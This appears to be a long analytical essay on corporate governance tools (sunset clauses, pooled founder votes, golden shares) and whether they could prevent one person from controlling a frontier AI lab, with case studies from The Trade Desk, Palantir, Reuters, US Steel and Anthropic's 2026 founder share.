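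When Class B made up 11.2% of the stock, it had 56% of the votes. Just above the 10% trigger it would have 53%, and just below it only 10%. With ten votes a share, a founder loses the majority at 9.1% of the equity anyway, so the trigger ends majority control only slightly early. It has a much bigger effect on the founder's influence after that, because a founder with 49% of the votes will usually still get their way and one with 10% often won't.

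Green had been selling shares, and the company was issuing stock to a growing staff. Even if he stopped selling, the trigger looked likely to take effect by early 2021. A committee of directors negotiated with him and agreed to replace the trigger with a fixed date, 22 December 2025, or the day he lost his job as chief executive if that came sooner. Class A shareholders also got some new rights.

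According to The Trade Desk (2020), the change needed two thirds of all the votes, counting Green's share of about 55%. It also needed a majority of the Class A votes, as a check by stockholders other than Green. The company delayed the decision by two weeks while it talked to stockholders, then won the Class A vote with 52% of the unaffiliated shares. A stockholder sued, but in 2022 a Delaware court found that the company had followed a proper process. The court did not rule on whether the deal was a good one.

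### The second extension

As the new date approached, the company proposed a ten-year extension. It had by then moved its incorporation from Delaware to Nevada. Quartr's *The Trade Desk (TTD) Proxy Filing summary* (2025) describes another negotiation by a committee of independent directors, but the terms were much less demanding than in 2020. Stockholders would get an annual advisory vote on executive pay, and the extension needed only a simple majority. The company argued that the structure had let it "invest boldly" and that its industry was at a turning point.

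*Double Trouble* (Grogan-Fenn, 2025) reports that this time Green's votes counted in full and independent holders had no separate vote. Green had 48.4% of the votes. Even if approval required a majority of all outstanding votes, he needed only about 3% of the votes held by others. The proposal also included an unrelated change on jury trials, so nobody could vote on the extension alone. It passed, and the Class B shares can now last until December 2035.

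Some holders of The Trade Desk's stock seem unhappy. At the annual meeting in May 2026, the director elected by Class A stockholders won the seat even though they withheld 169.3 million votes and cast 82.8 million in favor, according to the company's filing.

| Company | Trigger | Outcome | Did the controller's votes count? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rockwell Automation | Date | Special votes ended in 1997 | No vote needed |
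| Texas Roadhouse | Date | Ended in 2009 | No vote needed |
| Yelp | Ownership below 10% | Ended in September 2016 | No vote needed |
| Groupon | Date | Ended in October 2016 | No vote needed |
| MaxLinear | Date | Ended in March 2017 | No vote needed |
| The Trade Desk, 2020 | Ownership below 10% | Replaced with a five-year limit | Yes, but outsiders also voted separately |
| The Trade Desk, 2025 | Date | Extended by ten years | Yes |

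The five companies that let their sunset clauses take effect show that the clauses can end even very strong voting rights, such as those of Groupon's special shares, which had 150 votes each. Fisch and Solomon found in 2019 that no buyouts had followed, although analysts had expected a company like Yelp to be easier to buy without its special votes. The pair thought there had been too few cases to judge how losing the votes affects a company.

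Extensions may become more common as the technology companies that listed in the 2010s reach their sunset dates. Wise, a money-transfer company, extended its special votes by ten years in July 2025 by combining the extension and a plan to move its main listing to the United States in a single vote. One of its co-founders had publicly called for separate votes. Thomas Bolger of Minerva Analytics, which advises investors on voting, told Grogan-Fenn that a date is a sunset "in name only" if the controller can vote to extend it. The Trade Desk's experience supports his point. In 2020, when outsiders had a vote of their own, Green barely got his extension and had to accept a deadline. In 2025, he needed hardly any outsiders' support. Who may vote to change a sunset probably matters more than how many years it allows.

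### Do special votes become more harmful with age?

The case for sunsets rests largely on evidence that founder control helps young companies and hurts older ones. This pattern would also explain a puzzle raised in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (2019, since revised): why more and more young companies use supervoting shares if those shares lead to poor performance.

Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste tracked company valuations over time. As Fisch and Solomon summarise their findings, investors valued dual-class companies more highly than comparable single-class ones at listing, but the premium wore off in about six to nine years. Over the same years, the gap between the controllers' votes and their ownership grew. Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely studied business performance and found that, as dual-class companies aged, their profit margins and output per worker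 fell by more than those of single-class companies, and their innovation slowed faster.

In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compared dual-class companies that had sunsets with those whose special votes were perpetual. The two groups' valuations began to diverge two years after listing, and after seven or more years the companies with perpetual special votes traded at a significant discount to those with sunsets. Jackson described these results as preliminary.

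All of these results could partly reflect which companies choose which structure. Sought-after companies whose founders get extra votes will often disappoint investors later, whoever controls them, and that alone could make a premium fade. The decline in margins and productivity is harder to explain this way, so Kim and Michaely's findings are more convincing evidence that something goes wrong inside the company.

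Jackson's comparison has a further problem. A founder who agrees to a sunset may be more willing to listen to investors in general, and the company may do better for that reason. Jackson also had few old companies with date clauses to study. Winden found that only 3% of the companies in his survey that listed before 2010 had one, compared with 35% of those that listed from 2010 to 2017. Unless Jackson also counted other triggers, his seven-year result must depend on a handful of companies.

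### The argument over compulsory limits

Some investors and scholars want time limits to be compulsory. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017) propose that special votes end after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unaffiliated with the controller agree to extend them. They argue mainly that founders with small stakes will want to keep the structure long after it has stopped helping the company, because they bear little of the cost.

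In October 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors (CII) asked the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to refuse to list new dual-class companies unless they limited their dual-class structure to at most seven years. Minority shareholders could extend the limit by up to seven more years, according to the R Street Institute's letter *Time-Based Sunsets and the Problem of Early Unifications of Dual-Class-Share Structures* (2019), which calls the idea "extremely unwise". Nasdaq had considered a ten-year limit as early as 1985, Winden notes, but never adopted it. Neither exchange adopted CII's rule, and when SpaceX listed in 2026 its Class B rights had no end date.

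Fisch and Solomon object that any fixed number of years is arbitrary. Five years is too long for a founder whose plan was bad from the start, and ten may be too short for a company that develops cancer drugs, which can take up to fifteen years to reach the market. The periods companies pick don't seem to follow any logic either. Workday, a software company, chose twenty years when its two founders were 71 and 46, so the older one would be 91 when the special votes ended.

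They also worry about how founders behave as the date approaches. The law professor Jack Coffee calls a fixed date a "sharp cliff". A founder about to lose control has reason to use it while it lasts, perhaps by making self-serving deals, taking excessive risks or moving good opportunities to another company. This could be much worse at an AI lab than at an advertising company. The controller might rush out a model, move key researchers to a private venture, or use the lab's systems to secure a position that would outlast the votes. Event triggers can also end control abruptly, as the drop from 53% to 10% at The Trade Desk shows. But a founder can't always see an event coming, and some events, such as death, leave no chance to react.

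A vote by independent shareholders could give more time to a founder who deserves it, but Fisch and Solomon doubt that it would. Many large funds oppose dual-class stock as a matter of policy and might reject even a useful extension. Berger and colleagues add that founders who expect to lose such a vote will ask for more time at the start, say fifteen years when they think they need seven. This worry is reasonable, but their only evidence from an actual vote is The Trade Desk in 2020, where independent holders narrowly voted yes in return for a deadline. That is roughly the result one would hope for if voters took the question seriously.

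CII and Bebchuk and Kastiel make the stronger argument, mainly because their proposals don't require anyone to guess the right number of years. The date only forces a decision that the controller can't make alone. But Fisch and Solomon, who prefer events to dates, are right that events such as the founder's departure or a large fall in ownership are closer to what investors fear.

### Time limits when AI changes quickly

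Seven years is a long time in AI. If a lab had adopted a seven-year sunset when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the founder's special votes would not expire for almost three more years. The seven-year figure comes from research on when founder control stops benefiting investors, and that has no obvious connection to when a lab's systems become powerful enough for one person to misuse. If they could become that powerful within two or three years, a founder with a seven-year clause would have full control throughout the period that matters most.

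An end date would still help, because progress could be slower than expected and a person who controls a powerful lab for seven years is less dangerous than one who controls it for forty. A lab could also choose a much shorter limit, such as two years, with renewals that independent holders must approve. There is some precedent for short limits: EVO Payments, a card-processing company, filed to go public with a limit of three years. But frequent renewals would make the founder campaign for votes every two years, and investors might favour whoever promised the fastest growth.

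An ordinary sunset takes votes from the founder and leaves control with the public stockholders, who have no particular duty to be careful with AI. A lab therefore needs to decide who should have control afterwards. Anthropic's founders' share lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders stay in their joint company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg, but the trust's right to elect most of the board doesn't expire.

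After special votes end, the old board stays in office until stockholders replace it. Many companies elect only a third of their directors each year, so a new majority of stockholders may need two annual meetings to get a majority of the board. On a two-year timescale, that delay could eliminate most of the benefit of ending the special votes.

### Tying the trigger to capability

A lab could instead end special votes when its AI systems reach a certain level of ability. Berger and colleagues suggest that a charter could list conditions for extending a founder's control, including "the development of certain technology", and mention an AI company that doesn't want to sell its technology to the highest bidder. A lab worried about one-person control would have reason to end the founder's control after such a technical success.

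The charter would first have to define the capability. To limit one person's power, the definition should probably focus on how much of the lab's work its AI systems can do without willing staff, since staff who refuse orders are one of the few checks on a controller. It might be better to describe the capability in general terms and name an outside body to decide when a system has it than to specify a score on a published test. A score would be easier to write down, but tests go out of date quickly and a charter is hard to change. Delaware law allows a charter provision to depend on outside facts, including a decision by a named body, as long as the charter explains clearly how those facts take effect.

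OpenAI and Microsoft have tried something similar in a contract about commercial rights. The Information reported in 2024 that the companies had defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) partly by the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 they agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. A profit figure is easy to check but is a poor measure of danger, because a lab could use a dangerous system internally long before it earned that much. Experts can judge the system itself, but only if they have access to it.

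The hardest part of a capability trigger would be giving evaluators access to the lab's models. The person who stands to lose the votes also runs the lab, and could delay a test, keep the best model away from the evaluators or tell staff not to get the best performance out of it. The charter would need to cover unreleased models, give the evaluators a right to test on a fixed schedule, and count a refused or missed test as crossing the threshold. The person holding the special votes must not be able to choose or dismiss the evaluators. The clause would also have to cover affiliated companies, or that person could train the most capable model at one of them.

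The threshold should be lower than the level that would be dangerous, because transferring votes takes time and a controller could act in the meantime. A low threshold makes false alarms more likely, and a founder will fight hard against losing control permanently because of a mistaken test. The lab could instead suspend the special votes for as long as the evaluators' finding stands, and restore them if a second evaluation overturns it. The lab would also need to bar the founder from voting on any change to the clause. Otherwise the founder could extend it with almost no support from anyone else, as Green did in 2025.

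## Votes shared among several founders

A company can divide the decisive votes among several founders, so that each needs the support of some of the others. This prevents one founder from being in charge from the start, whereas a sunset clause leaves one in charge until it takes effect. Alphabet, the data-analysis company Palantir and Anthropic all divide votes this way. They differ most in what happens when the founders disagree.

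### Alphabet's two separate blocks

Larry Page and Sergey Brin own their Alphabet shares separately, and the charter doesn't require them to vote alike. Each has around a quarter of the votes, and together they have had slightly more than 51% in recent years. When they disagree, their votes nearly cancel out and the other stockholders decide. If Page has 26% of the votes and Brin has 25%, Page needs a little under half of the remaining 49% to approve a merger that Brin opposes, so he has to persuade other stockholders much as any other executive would.

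The arrangement has no end date. The charter apparently allows either founder to transfer his shares to the other, and the arrangement prevents one-person control only while neither does. A sale to outsiders would matter less. If Brin sold them all his shares, those shares would drop to one vote each and Page's portion of the votes would rise from 26% to about 34%, giving him a lot of influence but not a majority.

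### Palantir's pooled votes

Palantir's three founders, Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and Stephen Cohen, pool their votes. When the company listed in 2020, it created a class of founder stock, Class F, whose number of votes changes from one stockholder meeting to the next. Class F adds enough votes to bring the founders' combined total to 49.999999%. If their other pooled shares have 30% of the votes at a given meeting, Class F supplies the remaining 20 points. At every meeting some stockholders don't vote, so the founders' total is normally a majority of the votes cast.

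At Palantir, a trustee casts the three founders' pooled votes as a majority of them directs, so two founders can use the third's votes against his wishes. The third can vote independently only with shares he has kept outside the pool, whereas an Alphabet founder who disagrees with his co-founder can vote all his shares against him. The shares outside Palantir's pool can also raise the founders' combined share of the vote above half.

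Palantir's founders keep this power as long as they jointly own at least 100 million shares, now roughly 4% of the company. Because the threshold is fixed, it becomes a smaller fraction of the company whenever Palantir issues stock. The arrangement has no end date, and a founder can stay in the pool after leaving his job.

### How Anthropic's founder share works

In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve a similar arrangement. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* pointed out that, without extra votes, the founders' combined economic stake would have given them only a limited voice once the company went public.

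The new structure took effect with the listing in November. It includes a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. The share belongs to a limited liability company, the Founder LLC, which has seven members: Dario Amodei (the chief executive), his sister Daniela Amodei (the president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Any four members can decide how to cast all the share's votes, as Wise (2026) noted with some alarm in *Anthropic IPO Live*.

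Ben Mann, an eighth person whom Anthropic calls a co-founder, is not a member. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company as saying "it's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder".

The founders keep 50.1% of the votes when the company issues ordinary shares, whereas Zuckerberg's majority at Meta shrinks. If all the Class A shares together have A votes, the founders' Class F share has (0.501 / 0.499) × A, or about 1.004 votes for each Class A vote. Anthropic sold about 956 million new Class A shares in the listing (Anthropic, 2026). By this formula, the sale gave the Class F share about 960 million more votes, slightly more than the buyers of the new shares received.

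The general vote fills the three board seats that the Long-Term Benefit Trust doesn't. Before the listing, common stockholders elected two of these directors and investors with voting preferred shares elected the third, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The Founder LLC now has enough votes to fill all three by itself, so the founders have gained a seat that investors used to control.

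The same post describes a rule in the earlier charter that let the chief executive break ties on the board. A tie is unlikely when all seven seats are filled, but if one of the trust's seats were vacant, the three directors chosen by the founders could tie with the trust's remaining three. A chief executive who still had that casting vote would then decide the outcome.

### When the founders can't agree

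According to Popular AI's report on the filing, when the founders have no majority for how to vote, the Class F share's votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Lawyers call this mirrored voting. If a fraction a of the Class A votes supports a proposal, the total in favour is 0.501a + 0.499a = a, so the Class A holders decide the matter as if the founders' share did not exist.

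Seven members voting yes or no can tie only if someone abstains. After one founder leaves, a tie no longer requires an abstention, because six people can split three to three. Mirrored voting gives the founders a reason to settle their differences, since public investors make the decision if they don't.

A mirrored vote would count a founder's personal Class A shares and any other shares the founder can vote. This gives Dario Amodei, the chief executive, an advantage, because two irrevocable proxies among the exhibits to the filing let him vote the shares of two charities (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The charities' votes rarely matter while the founders are united, because the Class A holders can't win anyway, but they would help Amodei's side in a deadlock between founders.

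### Rights of the other owners

Class A stock has one vote a share, but unless the founders deadlock, its holders can't change the result of a general vote or the election of the three directors "regardless of how they vote" (Anthropic's filing, quoted by Wise). They share fully in the company's profits and growth in value, so anyone who bought in November got a financial claim with very little power.

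Class N holders can vote only where the law requires it. Delaware law, for example, lets non-voting holders vote on a charter change that would harm the rights of their class. The largest holders are Amazon, with 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the listing, and Google, with 13.4%, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Together they own more than a quarter of the company but can't vote for directors. Nvidia, Microsoft and several other suppliers bought Class N shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside the public offering.

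Class N shares generally become Class A shares and gain votes when a strategic partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its whole stake to pension funds, the founders would still hold 50.1% of the vote, because the Class F share's votes would rise with the number of Class A votes.

Amazon and Google have influence of another kind, because Anthropic relies on them for computing power and money. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner adds that the existence of such contractual rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. But a company that wanted to influence the lab would probably find a funding condition more useful than a minority vote.

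### Who leaves, who replaces them, and when it ends

A founder can lose LLC membership by quitting Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares, or being removed for "cause", according to a Reuters article carried by Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The list does not include dismissal without cause. If it is complete, the chief executive can't remove a dissenting founder's vote just by firing the founder, which is an important protection because the other founders work at the company he runs.

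Class F ends if fewer than three members remain for 90 days, but the count includes "co-founders or their successors", according to the same article. A group that replaces its departing members could therefore keep the 50.1% even after every founder has left. Palantir's version depends more on three particular people, although it has no time limit either.

If Class F expires, the directors will move to staggered three-year terms. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters article, says companies once favoured this structure as a defence against hostile takeovers. Public stockholders would then control the general vote, but the staggered terms would delay any change of directors.

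### How much each founder's vote counts

One way to measure a member's power is to count how often that member's vote would change the result. Suppose the seven founders vote independently on a yes-or-no question. One founder's vote is decisive only when the other six split three to three. Those six can vote in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and 20 of those are even splits, so each founder is decisive in 31% of cases.

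If Dario and Daniela Amodei always vote together, they decide the outcome in 20 of the 32 ways the other five can vote, or 62.5%. These are the 10 cases in which two of the five are in favour and the 10 in which three are. With fewer than two in favour, the proposal fails even with the siblings' support, and with more than three it passes without them.

Each of the other founders loses power as a result. A founder outside the pair is decisive only when exactly three of the other six vote in favour. This happens in 8 of 32 cases, or 25%. In four of them, the siblings and one of the remaining four founders vote in favour, and in the other four, the siblings vote against and three of the remaining four vote in favour. If one more founder always sided with the siblings, the bloc of three would be decisive in 14 of 16 cases, or 87.5%.

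These figures treat every combination of votes as equally likely, which is certainly wrong for people who have worked together for years. They usually agree, and when they do, no single vote is decisive. There is no public evidence that the siblings always vote together. The calculation is useful for comparing positions but not for predicting votes. If the siblings do vote together, they need two of the other five to win, and defeating them takes at least four of the five.

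The siblings' position improves as other founders leave. The table assumes that both siblings stay and vote together, and that nobody replaces the founders who leave.

| Members left | Votes needed to direct Class F | Others the siblings need | How often the siblings are decisive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 4 | 2 of 5 | 62.5% |
| 6 | 4 | 2 of 4 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 of 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 of 2 | 75% |
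| 3 | 2 | None | 100% |

The last row is possible under Anthropic's rules. Under the filing, a majority of the continuing founders can direct the vote, and Class F expires only when fewer than three members remain. Three members would therefore keep the full 50.1%, and two of them could decide how to cast it. If those two were the Amodeis, the third member's vote would never affect the outcome.

During the 90 days before Class F lapses, two remaining members would both have to agree, or the votes would follow Class A. A sole remaining member would presumably count as a majority and could briefly control the share, which no one person could do at any other time.

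### Is the group a check on its chief executive?

Reuters contrasts Anthropic with SpaceX, which Musk alone controls, and writes that Anthropic's plan would spread power beyond its chief executive to a group of core executives. This is an accurate description of the votes. Dario Amodei can't win a general vote without at least three other founders. His board seat is one of the three that the general vote fills, so four of the other founders could vote him off the board. Musk's and Zuckerberg's fellow owners have no comparable power over them.

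Critics mostly object to the group's small size and to how long its members could stay. Wise calls seven people worryingly few and four worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to "largely run Anthropic indefinitely" and says they can overrule the trust with the employees' votes.

The group's independence matters more than its size in preventing one-person control. Two of the seven, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are brother and sister. Daniela also chairs the board, and Anthropic's status as a controlled company lets it put her on the committee that nominates directors. The other five work at the company, which Dario runs as chief executive. All seven left OpenAI in 2020 and, as Reuters notes, have stayed united since. The founders may well share Dario's blind spots, and may find it hard to vote against a friend, brother or boss even when they think he is wrong.

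One advantage of their closeness is that someone like Brown, who is responsible for Anthropic's computing, or Olah, who leads important research, is much more likely than an outside director to notice if the chief executive misuses the lab's systems. Most boards lack members with that kind of knowledge.

The founders' power to act on the knowledge is more limited. The Class F share gives them votes on directors and on proposals that go to stockholders, but no right to stop a training run or a model release. A founder who objected to a release would have to argue inside the company or persuade directors to act. Three founders might still get their way by threatening to leave, because losing all three at once would badly damage the lab.

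Carrying out that threat would weaken the opposition, however, because a founder who quits Anthropic can lose membership of the LLC. If three founders resigned in protest and nobody replaced them, the siblings would need the support of only one of the two other remaining members to direct the founders' share, instead of two of five. The rule makes sense as a way to keep control with people who still work on the company's mission, but the founders most willing to resign over a disagreement are the first to lose their votes.

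Nobody knows how the seven would behave in a serious dispute. By early December 2026 the Class F share had been in force for only about two weeks, and the founders had not split openly over a vote. Their long record of agreement is some evidence that the group will stay together, but not that they would restrain Dario Amodei if he wanted something dangerous. Alphabet and Palantir provide little evidence either, because neither company's founders have had a well-known public fight over how to use their votes.

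## Golden shares: a veto held by a government or guardian

At Alphabet, Palantir and Anthropic, the other founders are best placed to restrain any one founder. A golden share instead gives a veto to an outsider, usually a government or a body of guardians. The company issues one special share, normally with no claim on its profits, and its charter lists the decisions that need the holder's consent. Changes to the list must also need that consent, because otherwise a controlling stockholder could repeal the list.

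The American steelmaker US Steel has a carefully drafted golden share, whose terms Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces. The company may not take a listed step "directly or indirectly by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise" without consent, and any such step taken without it is void. So a controller can't escape the veto by merging the company into a new one with a different charter.

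A veto can stop a sale, a takeover or a move abroad. It usually can't replace a chief executive or direct daily work, so a founder who already runs a lab could keep giving its staff orders. A golden share also protects whatever arrangement exists when the company issues it. If SpaceX issued one with the usual rule against charter changes, the company would need the holder's consent to abolish Musk's special rights.

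### The Reuters Founders Share

The closest precedent for an AI lab is the Reuters Founders Share, because its designers wanted to stop any single owner from gaining control. Newspapers owned the news agency Reuters until it sold shares to the public in 1984. Under its 1941 principles, Reuters must never pass to "any one interest, group or faction". To protect these principles after the listing, Reuters set up a separate company, whose directors are called trustees, to hold the single Founders Share. According to Thomson Reuters, the share let the trustees restrict any shareholding to 15% and veto certain changes to Reuters' constitution, the British equivalent of a charter.

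The trustees enforce the limit by voting the share, whose number of votes grows as needed. Under the current version, they can vote if a buyer they haven't approved reaches 15% of the voting shares or tries to get control of 30%. The share then carries enough votes, alone or together with those of approved holders, to cancel the buyer's votes or make up a majority. Suppose a buyer has 40 of every 100 votes and proposes a new board. If many other stockholders don't vote, the buyer could win almost alone. The trustees could cast as many votes against the proposal as the buyer casts for it, leaving the decision to the other stockholders.

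For more than twenty years the trustees refused to relax the 15% limit. Thomson Reuters credits this refusal with defeating attacks on the agency's independence, though this is the company's own account. A limit like this can also discourage potential buyers from ever making a public bid.

In 2007 the Canadian publisher Thomson agreed to buy Reuters for about $17 billion, in a deal that would give Woodbridge, the Thomson family's holding company, a majority of the combined business. The trustees could have refused, but they decided that the merger would help secure Reuters' finances, according to *The Trust Principles*, a page on The Baron, a website for former Reuters staff. They exempted Woodbridge from the ownership limit, and Woodbridge promised to use its votes in support of the principles. The deal closed in 2008, and Woodbridge now holds roughly 70% of Thomson Reuters.

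The trustees could defend allowing the merger, since another of their principles calls for sparing no effort to develop the business, and joining a richer company arguably did that. But they held the share to keep Reuters from having a single owner, and they used their discretion to allow one. In The Baron's *Principles and power*, an interviewer asks a trustee whether the deal showed that they couldn't really block something both companies wanted. After a long pause, the trustee replies, "You've got a point there". The trustees had the legal power to refuse, but they would have been turning down money and security for Reuters with nothing to offer instead.

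The trustees are not set up to catch slower abuses either. Their chairman, Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, said in The Baron's *Trust Principles 'alive and well and kicking'* (2014) that they don't judge complaints but "try to maintain a dialogue" with the company.

A frontier lab needs far more outside money than Reuters did, so its guardians would probably face the same choice sooner. A lab could require a second body, such as a court, to approve any exception to an ownership limit. That would make the limit harder to waive, but it could also cause a lab that needed a rescuer to fail.

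### Privatised companies and the European court

The British government kept golden shares in many of the companies it privatised in the 1980s, often with a 15% limit on any one shareholder's stake, but it didn't always use them to block takeovers. In 1988 it let BP take over the oil company Britoil in return for assurances about Britoil's business in Scotland. In 1989 it gave up its golden share in the car maker Jaguar, fourteen months before the share was due to expire, so that Ford could buy the company. In 2019 Brazil chose not to veto Boeing's plan to take over most of the aircraft maker Embraer's airliner business, though Boeing later pulled out. These cases make golden shares look weaker than they are, because most buyers who expected a veto would not have bid. But they do show that a veto only works if its holder still wants to use it when a tempting offer arrives.

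From 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled against several governments' golden shares because they discouraged investment from other member states. France had required a minister's approval for anyone to exceed certain ownership levels in the oil company Elf Aquitaine, but had set no precise criteria for the decision. In 2003 the court also ruled against Britain's share in the airport operator BAA. It upheld Belgium's shares in two gas companies because the government had to object within a fixed period, could do so only to protect energy supplies, and had to give reasons that a court could review.

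The judges were protecting the free movement of capital, not preventing one-person rule, but the Belgian conditions also make a veto harder to abuse because the holder can't delay forever or refuse for a private reason.

### The US Steel share

The United States government got its first golden share in June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel. President Biden had blocked the purchase, and Donald Trump had opposed it during his campaign. Under the charter filed that month, US Steel needs consent to do any of ten things:

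- change its charter
- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or reincorporate abroad
- reduce or delay promised investment
- close, idle or sell its Granite City plant before June 2027, or its other plants before June 2035
- disregard the government's recommendations on trade cases
- make a material acquisition of an American business that competes with US Steel or with its suppliers
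- let its average spot prices fall below 85% of a market index
- take direct financial help from the Japanese government
- cut employees' base pay before June 2030
- make material changes to how it sources steel and raw materials.

Some of these vetoes amount to orders. A company that needs permission to disregard a recommendation has to follow it, and one that needs permission to charge below a set price has a minimum price. A long enough list of vetoes can therefore give the holder a say in how managers run the business, even though the holder can formally only refuse.

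The charter requires the consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" while he is president, and of the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. This contradicts the White House's statement to Spotlight PA (2025) that the share belongs to "whoever the president is". Trump (2025) wrote in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* that he holds the share himself. He named William Kimmitt, a Commerce Department official, to exercise the vetoes and David Shapiro, a lawyer from the same department, as a director. Both keep these roles while they work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise.

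The first reported use came within three months. In September 2025 US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City, Illinois, where about 800 people worked. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company that Trump would use his power, according to TribLive's *White House says it blocked U.S. Steel’s decision to stop processing steel* (2025). US Steel quickly reversed the decision, which left no formal refusal for anyone to challenge. Transport Topics quoted a White House statement attributing the reversal to "the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority".

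A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, defends the golden share. It argues that courts can't review a president's finding that a foreign purchase threatens national security, and that the company accepted the terms. It also argues that a veto is better than fixed rules because the company can try to persuade the government to allow a particular step. This flexibility is useful when conditions change, but it also lets the holder ask for something unrelated in return for consent.

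### China's special management shares

Chinese state bodies have taken small stakes, often 1%, in subsidiaries of large technology companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The social network Weibo had sold a similar stake the year before, and a fund linked to China's internet regulator later took one in an Alibaba subsidiary. The ByteDance director reportedly has a say in strategy, investment and senior appointments, and influence over who supervises content.

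An ordinary 1% stake would bring almost no influence. The control comes from the board seat and the special rights, which are more intrusive than those of most golden shares because a director hears about plans early and helps shape them. The subsidiary also matters because it can hold the licences that a Chinese service needs. TikTok has said the ByteDance stake concerns only Douyin, its Chinese sister app.

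Registration records don't show whether China's national AI fund, the one outside investor with votes in DeepSeek, also has a veto there.

These stakes probably limit founders, but they make the companies answer to a one-party government that few courts or newspapers can challenge. If the concern is one person controlling AI, that could easily be worse than control by a founder.

### Moving power from a founder to a president

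The same objection applies in a democracy. The US Steel share lets one politician veto ten decisions without giving reasons or meeting a deadline. After Trump leaves office, the charter requires the consent of two departments. This is only partly better, because a president can dismiss both secretaries, although more officials would have to go along with a bad decision. A president also commands the armed forces already, so adding control of a frontier lab could be more dangerous than leaving the lab with its founder.

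A dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, illustrates this worry. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In both uses, AI could replace soldiers or analysts who might refuse an order.

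Neither side held a golden share, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, treated Anthropic's contractual restrictions on Claude as a veto. At a meeting on 24 February 2026 he said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The supposed veto was only a contract term. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude, and it couldn't shut down a model once the department had it.

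Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a fair process and broken the law on supply chain risks. She found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage, since they had kept negotiating with the company after designating it a supply chain risk. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

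The dispute continued because Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable for the department to worry about restricted models failing during operations, and rejected the claim of retaliation. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

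A share like the one in US Steel would have given Trump a quieter way to put pressure on Anthropic. If Anthropic had needed his consent to buy a company or amend its charter before its stock market listing, he could have withheld it until Anthropic dropped the two restrictions. Anthropic could still have sued for retaliation, but it won in Lin's court partly because officials had explained their motives in angry public posts. If Trump had withheld consent without explanation, a judge would have had much less evidence of his motive.

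But the government can influence labs without a share. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release it without approval, according to Tom's Hardware. A written veto with narrow grounds might be an improvement if it replaced this kind of pressure, but the government would more likely have both.

### Proposals for public stakes in AI labs

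The American proposals of 2026 are mostly for public ownership of AI companies, not for a veto. The two are easy to confuse. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, for example, uses "golden share" to mean a partial equity stake. According to a Cato Institute estimate in Fortune (2026), the Trump administration held some kind of stake in roughly 20 companies by mid-2026.

Altman has suggested giving the government 5% of OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* says that his plan would have Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta agree to similar stakes. The aim is to share AI's profits with the public, and a 5% stake would do little to limit whoever controls a lab. The Foundation would still appoint OpenAI's directors, and Zuckerberg would still have a majority of the votes at Meta. The stake could also weaken regulation. Axios' *OpenAI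 courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. A golden share with no economic value would not give the government that interest.

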